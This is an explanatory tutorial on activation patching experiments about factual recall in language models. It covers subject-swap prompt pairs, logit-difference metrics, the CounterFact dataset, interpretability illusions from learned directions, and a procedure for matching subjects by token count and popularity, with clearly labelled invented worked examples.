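# Building subject-swap prompt pairs for experiments on factual recall in language models

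## Factual recall, activation patching and the role of the second prompt

Given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", a large language model will usually continue with "Paris". The answer isn't in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from what it learned in training. Researchers call this factual recall, and many have tried to find where in a model it happens. Their main tool is activation patching, which involves running the model on two prompts, copying part of its internal state from one run into the other, and checking whether the output changes. The second prompt is often the first one with a different subject, such as "The Colosseum is in".

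Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and answer, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). Some papers call the answer the "object" or "attribute". The prompt gives the subject and the relation, and the model has to fill in the answer. Because one relation fits many subjects, a template, which is a fixed wording with a gap for the subject, can produce a prompt for every landmark on a list. A subject swap keeps the template and replaces the subject with one that has a different correct answer.

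### Tokens, layers and the last subject token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Models differ in how they split names. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues note in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for running patching experiments.

The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model behind much of the early work, has 48 of them. At every layer, two blocks each add something to the vector at each position:

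h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the vector at token position i after layer l, a is the contribution of the attention block, and m is the contribution of the MLP block (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). Attention moves information between positions, but each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The MLP block works on one position at a time. Since the blocks add to a running total, researchers call the sequence of vectors at a position its residual stream. An activation is any of these intermediate quantities, whether the stream itself, the output of a block, or the output of one of the several heads that work in parallel within an attention block. After the last layer, the unembedding step turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts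 the logits into probabilities.

Because attention is one-way, the last token of the subject's name, such as "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower", is the first position where the model has access to the whole name. It also comes before the words that express the relation. If a model looks up facts about the subject before it processes the rest of the sentence, this token is the natural place for it to do so.

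### The three runs

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use exactly this pair of prompts to explain the method.

1. In the clean run the model processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the experimenter saves its activations. The output is "Paris".
2. In the swapped run the model processes "The Colosseum is in". The output is "Rome".
3. In the patched run the model processes "The Colosseum is in" again, but at one chosen place, say the MLP output of layer 17 at the last subject token, the experimenter overwrites the activation with the saved one. The rest of the computation proceeds as normal.

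If the third run moves towards "Paris", the copied activation carried information that distinguishes the two prompts. If the run still ends in "Rome", the relevant information was elsewhere, or this activation was not enough on its own. In a demonstration by Lincroft and colleagues, copying just the layer-20 residual stream at "Tower" into the Colosseum prompt changed the answer from "Rome" to "Paris". A research experiment repeats the patch at every layer and position and averages the results over many prompt pairs to map where patching changes the answer.

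Some results in such a map are fixed in advance. If both names fill the same positions, copying the input vectors of the whole subject turns the swapped prompt into the clean prompt. Copying the last layer's state at the last position produces the clean output. Both patches succeed completely whatever the model does in between, so the interesting cells are the ones in the middle. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that an activation saved at a given layer already reflects the clean versions of everything below it. A successful patch of the residual stream at layer 20 therefore shows that the needed information has arrived by that layer, but it could have arrived much earlier.

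### Copying in the other direction

The experimenter can also save activations from the Colosseum run and copy them into the Eiffel Tower run to find which patches stop the model from answering "Paris". Heimersheim and Nanda call the clean-to-swapped direction "denoising" and the reverse "noising". The names are a little misleading, because neither direction requires random noise. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the answer, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

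The two directions of patching can give opposite results. If the model needs both components A and B to produce the answer, restoring only one in the swapped run does nothing because the other is still wrong. Corrupting either one in the clean run breaks the answer, so only patching in the reverse direction identifies them. If either component is enough on its own, restoring A or B in the swapped run brings the answer back, but corrupting just one in the clean run has no effect because the other still works. Real models contain both arrangements. For instance, some attention heads become active only when another head fails, although they usually compensate only partially.

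### Measuring the effect

The simplest measure is the change in the probability of the clean answer:

probability effect = P_patched(Paris) − P_swapped(Paris)

The alternative is the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome). To make results comparable across prompts, experimenters usually divide the change in LD by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs:

normalised patching effect = (LD_patched − LD_swapped) / (LD_clean − LD_swapped)

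A value of 0 means the patch did nothing and 1 means it restored the clean run's preference in full. Values outside that range are possible, and a negative one means that the patch pushed the output further towards "Rome". Here is an invented example, with probabilities computed as if "Paris" and "Rome" were the only two candidates:

| Run | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "Rome" | LD | P(Paris) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
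| Clean | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| Swapped | 11 | 14 | −3 | 0.047 |
| Patched | 13 | 12 | 1 | 0.731 |

The normalised patching effect is (1 + 3) / (5 + 3) = 0.5, so the patch closes half of the gap in logit difference. The probability effect is 0.731 − 0.047 = 0.684, which is 72% of the gap in probability. A further patch of equal size in logits, taking LD from 1 to 5, would add only 0.26 to the probability. Contributions to the residual stream add up roughly linearly in logits, but probability exaggerates whichever one moves the answer past its rival. Probability also cannot fall below zero, so in this example a component that works against "Paris" could lower its probability by at most 0.047. Zhang and Nanda found that the measure can miss such components altogether.

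They recommend logit difference for these reasons, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most, but it can rise even when a patch restores nothing about the Eiffel Tower. For example, a patch that left "Paris" at 11 and lowered "Rome" from 14 to 10 would give LD = 1 and the same score of 0.5. Looking at the two logits separately as well would reveal this.

### The picture from 2022 and 2023

Interest in the second prompt grew out of experiments that did not use one. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) corrupted the subject by adding random noise to its token embeddings, at three times the embeddings' standard deviation, and then restored clean activations one place at a time. Across 1,000 factual prompts, GPT-2 XL gave the correct answer an average probability of 27.0%, which the noise reduced to 8.5%. Restoring a single residual-stream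 vector at the last subject token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. At the same token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs 1.6. They proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and output memorised facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

Restoring a single MLP output had almost no effect. The 6.6 points come from restoring ten adjacent layers at once, so a peak "at layer 17" means layers 13 to 22. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) calls the number of layers restored together the tracing window. The map is also an average, and Meng and colleagues show cases where the last subject token hardly matters. The decisive token is "Windows" in "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" in "Mitsubishi Electric".

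Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, then described factual recall as a sequence of steps. Their central experiment used each prompt on its own, with the subject intact. They blocked attention from the final position to other positions over a window of layers and measured how the probability of the answer changed in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, at earlier layers. So information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject does.

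To see what the last subject token holds by that stage, Geva and colleagues took the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to its vector and counted how many appear in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose through the layers to nearly half. Cancelling the early MLP blocks cut it by about 88%, while cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%. They call this stage subject enrichment. The final position then extracts the attribute specified by the relation, mostly through attention. In 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, at least one attention update at the final position had the eventual answer as its top token. They acknowledge that reading vectors as vocabulary tokens is only an approximation, and a poorer one in early layers. Still, these results are evidence that the last subject token matters, and they don't depend on the choice of a second prompt.

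Some of these findings also hold when the prompt is corrupted by swapping the subject. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) replaced subjects such as Michael Jordan with others such as Pelé in prompts like "Michael Jordan professionally played". Across 400 facts, they found strong effects at the last subject token in the early-to-middle layers of Mamba-2.8b, a model with neither attention nor MLP blocks.

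The roles of attention and MLP blocks seem less settled in newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Qwen-based models the earliest attention blocks contribute more to recall than the MLP blocks do. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) uses subject swaps to find the smallest sets of layers that can process a subject well enough to yield the answer. In LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, these sets usually had gaps, and most facts had at least one alternative set that also worked. This is the redundancy described above on a larger scale, and it casts doubt on the idea that a fact has a single location.

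### CounterFact

The 2022 and 2023 studies both drew their facts from CounterFact, a dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test edits to a model's stored knowledge. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects but only 749 answers, so many subjects share an answer. Its facts and templates come from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts, and its subjects and answers are all entries in the WikiData knowledge base.

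A typical CounterFact record pairs the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with the true answer, Ankara, and a false one, Glasgow. It also has two paraphrases, some prompts for generating longer text, and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects with the same true answer, such as other organisations based in Ankara. The counterfactual is the false answer. The record has no second subject with a different true answer, so a subject swap has to use one from another record with the same relation. The neighbourhood prompts can serve as a control in which the subject changes but the correct answer stays the same.

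A given model will not recall every fact in CounterFact. For their 1,000 prompts, Meng and colleagues had GPT-2 XL continue text from the templates and kept cases where it produced the correct answer before any other capitalised word. Geva and colleagues also kept only the queries that each model answered correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 and 1,199 for GPT-J. More recently, *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) builds patching pairs from CounterFact, such as "Rome is the capital of" and "Paris is the capital of", each followed by the same list of permitted answers.

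### What the second prompt decides

Patching can only reveal activations whose differences between the two runs affect the output. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Pairing it with the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates where the model represents the language of the prompt, while pairing it with "The Louvre is in" locates where the model handles the landmark. Pairing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" locates where the model chooses which attribute to recall. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a study of multiple-choice answering, states that the second prompt "essentially defines the task".

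A careful experimenter would choose differences that large on purpose, but smaller ones come in unnoticed. The Louvre and the Colosseum have different answers, but they may also differ in how many tokens their names take, how often they appeared in the training data, and how easily the answer can be guessed from the name alone. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, even switching from noise to subject swaps was enough to shrink the MLP peak in GPT-2 XL to a fraction of its height. When a patching experiment maps where a model recalls facts, it is therefore unclear how much of the map comes from the model and how much from the choice of the second prompt.

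## What a subject swap can and cannot identify

A patch can have an effect only where the clean and swapped activations differ. Call the difference at a given site d:

d = h_clean − h_swapped

The patch adds d, the difference between the two runs' activations at the site, to the swapped run. If d is small, the logit difference changes by roughly g · d, where the gradient g measures how strongly the output responds to changes at that site. This product is near zero if changes at the site barely affect the output, but also if the site carries essential information that is the same in both runs, because then the patch adds almost nothing. Lincroft and colleagues give the usual interpretation of a patch that changes nothing, that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere", but this is only safe to conclude about information that differs between the two prompts.

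The Colosseum pairs from Heimersheim and Nanda vary the language, the landmark or the attribute in question, so they give three different maps of which parts of the model matter, and none is a complete map of how the model answers.

### A subject is a bundle

Changing only the landmark in a prompt changes many variables at once. Going from the Eiffel Tower to the Colosseum changes the city, country and local language, as well as the building's type, age and material. The name changes from a surname plus an everyday noun to a single distinctive word, and its tokens and frequency in the training data change too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, lists patching correlated variables together among the main risks of the method.

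If the activation is roughly a sum of parts, as many interpretability researchers assume, then so is the difference:

d = d_city + d_country + d_type + d_name + d_popularity + …

The patch adds all of these at once, so the experimenter measures their combined effect. A large effect at a site therefore shows that one or more of them pass through it and push the output towards "Paris", but it doesn't show that "Paris" is stored there.

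This is easiest to see at the last subject token. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the activation at "Tower" depends only on "The Eiffel Tower", because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. It would be identical if the prompt continued "is made of" or "opened in the year". The model cannot have picked out "Paris" as the answer at this position, because the words that specify a location come later. The activation might hold Paris among many other attributes, as Geva and colleagues' work on subject enrichment suggests. The patch would succeed in that case, but it would also succeed if the activation held just enough to identify the Eiffel Tower and later layers looked up the city.

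### Why the relation stays hidden

Both prompts in a subject swap express the same relation, so most of the computation that processes the relation cancels out when the two runs are compared. In a template that puts the relation first, such as "The city that is home to the Eiffel Tower is", the activations for every word before the name are identical in both runs at every layer. Patching them therefore has no effect, however much the model relies on them.

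When the relation follows the subject, the activations at "is in" differ between the runs because these words can attend to the name. A patch there mostly picks up information about the subject that has moved forward. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these finds components that treat Merkel and Biden differently, but misses any that only establish that the answer should be a country. The logit difference also hides such components, because raising every country's logit equally leaves it unchanged.

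Geva and colleagues' attention-blocking experiments showed that factual recall relies heavily on the relation, but a subject swap would show little of this reliance.

A relation swap can help identify sites that carry the relation, which a subject swap holds fixed. The experimenter keeps the subject and changes "in the city of" to "in the country of". Changing both the subject and the relation can help distinguish what a site carries. Suppose the activation at the final position of "The Colosseum is in the city of" is patched into the same position of "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of". If the activation carries only the relation, the patched run should answer "Paris". If it carries only the subject, the answer should be "Italy". "Rome" would mean that it carries both, or the finished answer, and "France" that it carries too little of either to matter. In practice the patched run may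 well give a mixture, so all four logits are worth recording. A relation swap also changes the type of answer along with the question, so it cannot separate the effects of those two changes.

### Same-answer swaps

Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Louvre changes many of the subject's attributes but keeps the city the same, so it can serve as a control for the swap to the Colosseum. The experimenter runs the Eiffel Tower prompt twice, patching the same site with the Colosseum's activation in one run and the Louvre's in the other. If the site carries only the answer, the Colosseum's activation should make "Paris" less likely and "Rome" more likely, and the Louvre's should have no effect.

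| Effect of the Colosseum's activation | Effect of the Louvre's activation | Likely reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" falls, "Rome" rises | None | The site carries the city, or something that leads to it |
| "Paris" falls, "Rome" rises | "Paris" falls, but less | The site carries the city along with other things that recall depends on |
| "Paris" falls, "Rome" does not rise | "Paris" falls about as much | Any foreign subject disrupts recall here, so the effect says little about the answer |
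| None | None | Later layers ignore the site, another route compensates, or the site does the same work for every landmark |

The same-answer swap in the top row cannot distinguish a site that stores the answer from one that identifies the subject. If the site carries the subject's full identity and later layers look up the city, patching in the Louvre effectively produces a Louvre run, and the answer is still "Paris".

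To test whether a site carries more than the city, the experimenter can use a second relation and copy the activation at the last token of "the Louvre" into "The Eiffel Tower opened in the year", where the right answers differ (1889 for the tower, 1793 for the museum). If the year changes, the site carries more than the city. Both landmarks are also in France, so the control cannot separate city from country. Patching a landmark from Lyon into a prompt about the tower's city would separate them, because the answer should stay "Paris" if the site carries only the country and shift towards "Lyon" if it carries the city.

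The control subject, which shares the original subject's answer, needs to be chosen as carefully as the original pair. If the Louvre is less like the Eiffel Tower in token length or popularity than the Colosseum is, swapping it in may disrupt the run for reasons unrelated to the answer. Averaging over several same-answer subjects, such as those in CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts, reduces this problem.

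The normalised patching effect can also be misleading here. Both unpatched runs prefer "Paris", so its usual denominator, the gap between their logit differences, is close to zero. If the Eiffel Tower run has a logit difference of 5 and the Louvre run 4.6, a trivial shift of 0.2 would score 0.5. Dividing by the gap for the Colosseum pair makes more sense. That gap was 8 in the previous section's invented example, so the same shift would score 0.025.

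Heimersheim and Nanda separate properties in a similar way for another common test, indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model has to complete "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes both the correct name and its position in the first sentence. Also reversing the two names in the first sentence changes the correct name but keeps it second, so components that track only its position no longer show up in the results.

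### Sufficiency, necessity and redundancy

Whether an activation counts as sufficient or necessary depends on the pair of prompts. A patch that changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris" is sufficient given everything else the Colosseum run already had, including the English sentence and the question about a location.

In a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda, the effect of restoring a component's output depends on which words the comparison prompt keeps, even though the circuit is the same. The model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one attention head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which responds to the two words together. If the comparison prompt is two random words, restoring the head's output does not recover "Prize" because "Peace" is still missing. If the comparison prompt keeps "Peace" and replaces only "Nobel", restoring the same output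 would be enough.

Their example also shows that a sufficient set is usually smaller than the circuit. Restoring only the neuron's clean activation brings back "Prize", because that activation already reflects the clean head and the clean words. Restoring a cross-section of the circuit is therefore enough to restore the behaviour, but preserving the behaviour when all other components have corrupted activations requires the whole circuit.

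In a subject swap, unlike in noise corruption, both runs recall a fact. Copying the Colosseum's activation into the Eiffel Tower run therefore tests both whether the original activation was necessary for "Paris" and whether the new one is sufficient for "Rome". If "Paris" becomes less likely but "Rome" does not become more likely, the result supports only the claim of necessity, and general disruption could also explain it.

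This also complicates the usual account of redundancy, in which corrupting one of two sufficient routes does no harm. That account assumes that a corrupted route is silent, but in a subject swap it actively supports the other answer. Suppose, as another invented example, that two identical routes each add to the logit difference, and that the model knows one landmark better than the other:

| Support from each route | Clean LD | Swapped LD | LD with one route patched, in either direction | Does restoring one route give "Paris"? | Does corrupting one route remove "Paris"? |
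| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eiffel Tower +3, Colosseum −1 | 6 | −2 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Eiffel Tower +1, Colosseum −3 | 2 | −6 | −2 | No | Yes |

Each route looks sufficient but unnecessary when the better-known subject is in the clean prompt, and necessary but insufficient when it is in the swapped prompt, even though the circuit is the same. The normalised patching effect is 0.5 in every case, which is a good reason to report it instead of counting flipped answers.

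Backup components become active only when another component fails, so they cause the two directions to give different results even on a continuous measure. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that the backup restores about 70% of what is lost. At that rate, corrupting a head that contributes 3 logits would make it appear to contribute only 0.9. It seems plausible that a subject swap triggers less of this compensation than noise does, since the patched head still gives a confident, though wrong, answer.

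### Flipping a fact through a dormant pathway

One way to break up the bundle is to copy only part of an activation. The experimenter picks a direction, a unit vector v, and replaces the activation's component along v while leaving the rest alone. Patching from the Colosseum into the Eiffel Tower prompt then gives:

h_patched = h_Eiffel + (v · h_Colosseum − v · h_Eiffel) v

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses gradient descent to find a direction v for which the patch produces the desired output. Even if patching along v alone changes "Paris" to "Rome", v may not encode the city.

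Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tested that inference on pairs of facts. They took the first 1,000 records of CounterFact and kept the facts that GPT-2 XL recalled correctly. From each relation with at least five facts, they sampled five pairs of distinct facts, which gave 40 pairs over 8 relations. They then patched the hidden activation of an MLP block from the last token of one subject to the last token of the other, along a direction found with DAS.

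Patching only the learned directions often flipped the answer, but replacing the entire hidden activation at the same site, which includes those directions, had a negligible effect on the logit difference. The learned directions are therefore unlikely to be how the model normally recalls the fact.

Their explanation is that the learned direction combines two unrelated parts. A "disconnected" part differs between the two subjects but has no influence on the output. Many such directions exist because an MLP block compresses its hidden activation when it writes to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, the block compresses 3,072 dimensions to 768, which discards at least three quarters of them. A "dormant" part could influence the output but has nearly the same value for both subjects. Patching along the sum of the two uses the difference in the disconnected part to push the dormant part to a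 value it never normally takes.

In their toy example, a network turns an input x into three hidden values (x, 0, x) and outputs 2 × the second + 1 × the third, which is x. The first value is disconnected from the output, the second is dormant because it is always 0, and the third determines the output. Patching from input 5 into input 1 along the diagonal between the first two values changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the patch had copied the input. Copying the first two values in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

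For the fact pairs, Makelov and colleagues found that the disconnected part of the learned direction closely resembled the overall difference between the two subjects' activations. Removing this part eliminated the effect. Any difference between the names can therefore trigger the effect, even one unrelated to cities, as long as DAS can couple it to a direction that makes "Rome" more likely.

The same reasoning applies to fact editing. Makelov and colleagues show that for each of these patches, a small edit to the MLP block's weights changes the block's output at that token in the same way. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that isn't involved in recalling the fact, which would explain why *Does Localization Inform Editing?* found that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored.

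Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They point out that natural activations vary along disconnected directions too, so a good direction can fail the test. In the toy network, patching the third value alone copies the input correctly, but removing its disconnected part reduces the effect by 80%. They also object to training a separate direction on each pair of facts with no held-out examples. DAS could then learn to return the one answer it was trained on, and the direction would probably not work for any other fact.

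The objection to the test is fair, but it doesn't explain why patching the whole activation failed. Makelov and colleagues also found directions that worked on IOI after they replaced the MLP block's weights with random numbers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such directions reflect something the model learned. The two sides disagree less about the fact experiment than it seems, since neither thinks that flipping a single pair shows where a fact is stored. A direction trained on many subject pairs and tested on new subjects would be better evidence, particularly if copying the whole activation at that site also worked.

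### Whether patched activations are natural

Copying a whole activation avoids this problem, because the dormant part has its usual value. But the activation still goes into a run about a different subject, and the model may never produce that combination by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside their natural distribution. Some of these departures are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others activate pathways that ordinary inputs leave unused.

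Checking whether a patched activation looks normal doesn't show whether the patch works through the model's usual pathway or a dormant one. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that a learned direction can activate a dormant pathway with an edit no larger than the natural difference between the two activations. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this by planting hidden pathways in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on all of the benchmark's ordinary prompts. When the planted pathways were of a kind that pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, between 81% and 100% of DAS's successes on a pronoun-gender task went mainly through them. The patched activations in successes that depended on a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than those in genuine successes.

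Their results for whole-activation patching in unmodified models are more reassuring. Liu and Chen reran each successful patch while keeping later MLP neurons within their range in ordinary runs with the same answer. No successful whole-activation patch in any of the models lost more than a typical decision margin. The same check detected 80% to 94% of the cases that relied on planted pathways with out-of-range neurons, so it would probably have detected a common problem of that sort. It detected at most 2.6% of cases where each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also covered only MLP neurons at the final position, and the tasks were pronoun gender, subject–verb agreement and IOI. Patches between two facts could behave differently, especially at the last subject token, where the model has to use the copied activation together with the remaining tokens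 of another name.

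## How to select and match the subjects, step by step

The choice of subjects partly determines how well an activation copied from one run fits into another. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum differ in more than their cities, as any two landmarks do, but a long list of landmarks usually contains some pairs with similar popularity and names with the same number of tokens. Using those pairs reduces the activation differences due to name form and popularity. It doesn't eliminate them, because two three-token names still consist of different tokens, and popularity is only a proxy for how often a name appeared in the training data.

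The procedure works on one relation and one model at a time.

1. Choose a relation with one clear answer per subject, and a template that asks for it. The logit difference compares two specific tokens, so a subject with several correct answers makes it hard to interpret.
2. Collect candidate subjects of one type, with their answers and popularity. Mixing mountains with countries would add a difference that has nothing to do with the answer.
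3. Run the model on every prompt and keep the facts it answers correctly. If the model doesn't know where a landmark is, the clean run has no preference for a patch to restore.
4. Tokenise each subject inside the template, with its leading space, and count the tokens in the name. A name can split differently in a sentence from how it splits alone.
5. Group the subjects by token count. Every position in one run then has a counterpart in the other.
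6. Within each group, rule out pairs whose answers start with the same token. The two logits would be the same number, and the logit difference would be zero in every run.
7. Rule out pairs whose popularity differs by more than a stated tolerance on a log scale. Otherwise a patch from a famous landmark into an obscure one could have an effect because of the fame.
8. Choose the final pairs, run each in both directions, and report how many candidates each filter removed. Using both directions stops the result from depending on which subject came first, and the counts show how select a group the surviving facts are.

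### The relation and the candidates

"The Eiffel Tower is in" works as an illustration, but it can reasonably continue with "France" or "the" as well as "Paris". In their dataset, Zhang and Nanda end this prompt with "is in the city of", which makes continuations other than a city less likely. Some subjects have several correct answers even with a specific template. "The official language of Switzerland is" has this problem, so Switzerland should be removed from the list.

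It also helps if the relation has many different answers. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) includes 21 facts about continents, which have only six distinct answers. Subjects with the same answer cannot form a swap, and an average over the remaining pairs would mostly repeat a few contrasts, such as Europe against Asia. Pairs that fail for this reason are still useful as same-answer controls. Running the same selection but requiring the same answer produces controls matched on length and popularity, as the previous section recommended.

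CounterFact is the usual source of candidates, but experimenters can add to it. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) combines CounterFact prompts with WikiData facts about who created an album, film or series. This raised the number of prompts answered correctly from 5,063 to 12,135 for Llama-2-7b and from 5,495 to 13,995 for Llama-3-8b.

### Deciding which facts the model knows

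Researchers differ in how strictly they apply this filter. Afendulev and colleagues let the model generate up to 12 tokens and accept the answer if it contains the true value and not a chosen false one. This suits models that reply in sentences, but it is too lenient for an experiment that measures the logit difference immediately after the prompt. A model that would continue with "the beautiful city of Paris" passes, even though "Paris" may score poorly at the position the experimenter measures. A stricter rule requires the first token of the correct answer to be the model's top prediction at that position. Zhang and Nanda used this rule in an arithmetic experiment, drawing 200 prompts and discarding those with a wrong top token. Adding a minimum probability removes answers that are correct by chance, but it also restricts the study to facts the model recalls reliably.

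The filter removes many prompts even without a minimum probability. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* reports 5,063 and 5,495 correct prompts, each about a quarter of the number of records in CounterFact. That is still plenty for a study that doesn't pair subjects, such as the one by Choe and colleagues, who sampled 100 correctly completed sentences. Matching needs a larger pool because it has to divide the remaining prompts by relation, then by token count, and then find pairs of subjects with similar popularity.

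### Counting the tokens

Many tokenizers attach the space before a word to the word's first token, so "Paris" with a leading space is a different token from "Paris" without one. A name at the very start of a prompt has no leading space and may split into a different number of tokens than it would in mid-sentence. The safe method is to tokenise the finished prompt and count the tokens that overlap the name's characters. The answer also needs its leading space, because the model will produce it in mid-sentence.

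Two prompts can have the same number of tokens even if their subject names do not. One of Zhang and Nanda's pairs is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". The prompts are equally long in tokens, but only the first begins with "The", so if "The" is a single token, "Kinkakuji Temple" is one token longer than "Eiffel Tower". The last subject tokens still line up, because the same words follow both names. But the first token of "Kinkakuji" lines up with "The", so a patch at that position swaps part of a name for an article. Counting the name's tokens separately and keeping the article in the template avoids this.

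For some tasks, restricting the inputs is easier than matching them. In their arithmetic experiment, Zhang and Nanda limited the operands for addition to at most 250 because the tokenizer splits large integers. For another task, they kept only years that the tokenizer splits into two two-digit halves. There are enough numbers to allow this, but a list of landmarks with one-token names would be short and probably full of very famous places.

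### The matching algorithm

In the pseudocode below, `p_min` is the minimum probability for a known fact and `tolerance` is the largest permitted difference in log popularity.

```
SELECT_PAIRS(candidates, template, model, p_min, tolerance):

    known = []
    for c in candidates:
        prompt = template with c.subject in the gap
        a      = first token of (" " + c.answer)
        p      = next-token probabilities of model after prompt
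        if a is the top token and p[a] >= p_min:
            c.first_answer_token = a
            c.length = number of prompt tokens overlapping c.subject
            add c to known

    eligible = []
    for each unordered pair (x, y) in known:
        gap = |log10(x.popularity) - log10(y.popularity)|
        if  x.length == y.length
        and x.first_answer_token != y.first_answer_token
        and gap <= tolerance:
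            add (x, y, gap) to eligible

    pairs = the subset of eligible in which
                no subject appears twice,
                the number of pairs is as large as possible, and
                the sum of the gaps is as small as that number allows

    return pairs, plus the counts left after each test
```

A log scale compares ratios. An extra 900 page views a month makes a subject with 100 views ten times as popular, but hardly changes the popularity of a subject with 100,000. On a base-10 scale, a tolerance of 0.3 allows one subject to be up to about twice as popular as the other, and 0.5 allows a factor of about 3.2. Neither value is special. The experimenter should fix the tolerance before patching anything, because trying several and keeping the clearest map would defeat the purpose of matching.

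Using each subject at most once prevents one unusual landmark from influencing dozens of pairs. This rule also makes the last step a maximum matching problem, which common graph libraries can solve. Repeatedly taking the closest remaining pair is simpler, but it can leave usable subjects without a partner.

When a pair is run in both directions, each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the swapped one. Reversing the roles produces the same patched run as noising, so the two directions cover both denoising and noising. The two results are not independent observations because they come from the same two prompts, so it is better to average them within each pair and base error bars on the number of pairs.

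### A worked example

Here are eight invented landmarks for the template "[subject] is in the city of". The numbers are also invented, and we assume that "San Diego" and "San Francisco" start with the same token. The minimum probability is 0.20 and the tolerance is 0.30.

| Landmark | Answer | Tokens in name | log10 popularity | Probability of correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Paris | 3 | 4.00 | 0.62 |
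| B | Rome | 3 | 4.25 | 0.55 |
| C | Berlin | 3 | 4.35 | 0.48 |
| D | Madrid | 3 | 4.60 | 0.71 |
| E | Lisbon | 3 | 4.30 | 0.06 |
| F | Vienna | 5 | 4.20 | 0.44 |
| G | San Diego | 2 | 3.70 | 0.35 |
| H | San Francisco | 2 | 3.80 | 0.51 |

E fails because the model doesn't recall the answer. F is the only landmark with a five-token name, so it has no match. G and H match each other in length and popularity, but their answers start with the same token. That leaves A, B, C and D, with popularity gaps of 0.25 for A–B, 0.10 for B–C and 0.25 for C–D. The gaps for the other three pairs exceed the tolerance.

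The matching algorithm selects A–B and C–D. Taking the closest pair first would select B–C and leave A and D without partners, because they are 0.60 apart. In a small pool, two moderately close pairs are usually better than one very close pair. An experimenter who disagrees can lower the tolerance to 0.20, which leaves B–C as the only eligible pair.

| After this step | Subjects with a possible partner | Possible pairs |
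| --- | --- | --- |
| All candidates | 8 | 28 |
| Model knows the answer | 7 | 21 |
| Same token count | 6 | 7 |
| Different first answer token | 4 | 6 |
| Popularity within tolerance | 4 | 3 |
| Each subject used once | 4 | 2 |

Counting both subjects and pairs is worthwhile because a filter can remove many pairs but few or no subjects. The length filter removes one subject but two thirds of the possible pairs, and the popularity filter halves the number of pairs without removing any subjects.

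Selection also skews the sample toward more popular landmarks and toward facts the model already recalls with higher probability. The model's average probability for the correct answer is 0.47 across all eight landmarks and 0.59 across the four that remain. Average log popularity rises from 4.15 to 4.30, which is a factor of about 1.4 in popularity. In a real study, a shift like this would limit the conclusion to well-known subjects, and readers can notice it only if the paper describes the facts both before and after selection.

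### PairedFacts

Zhang and Nanda built PairedFacts to compare subject swaps with random noise. It contains 145 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and Known1000, which is a set of facts that Meng and colleagues gathered by testing GPT-2 XL. Both prompts in a pair have the same length under the GPT-2 tokenizer and have different answers. Each prompt serves once as the clean prompt and once as the swapped prompt, so the dataset provides 290 directed comparisons.

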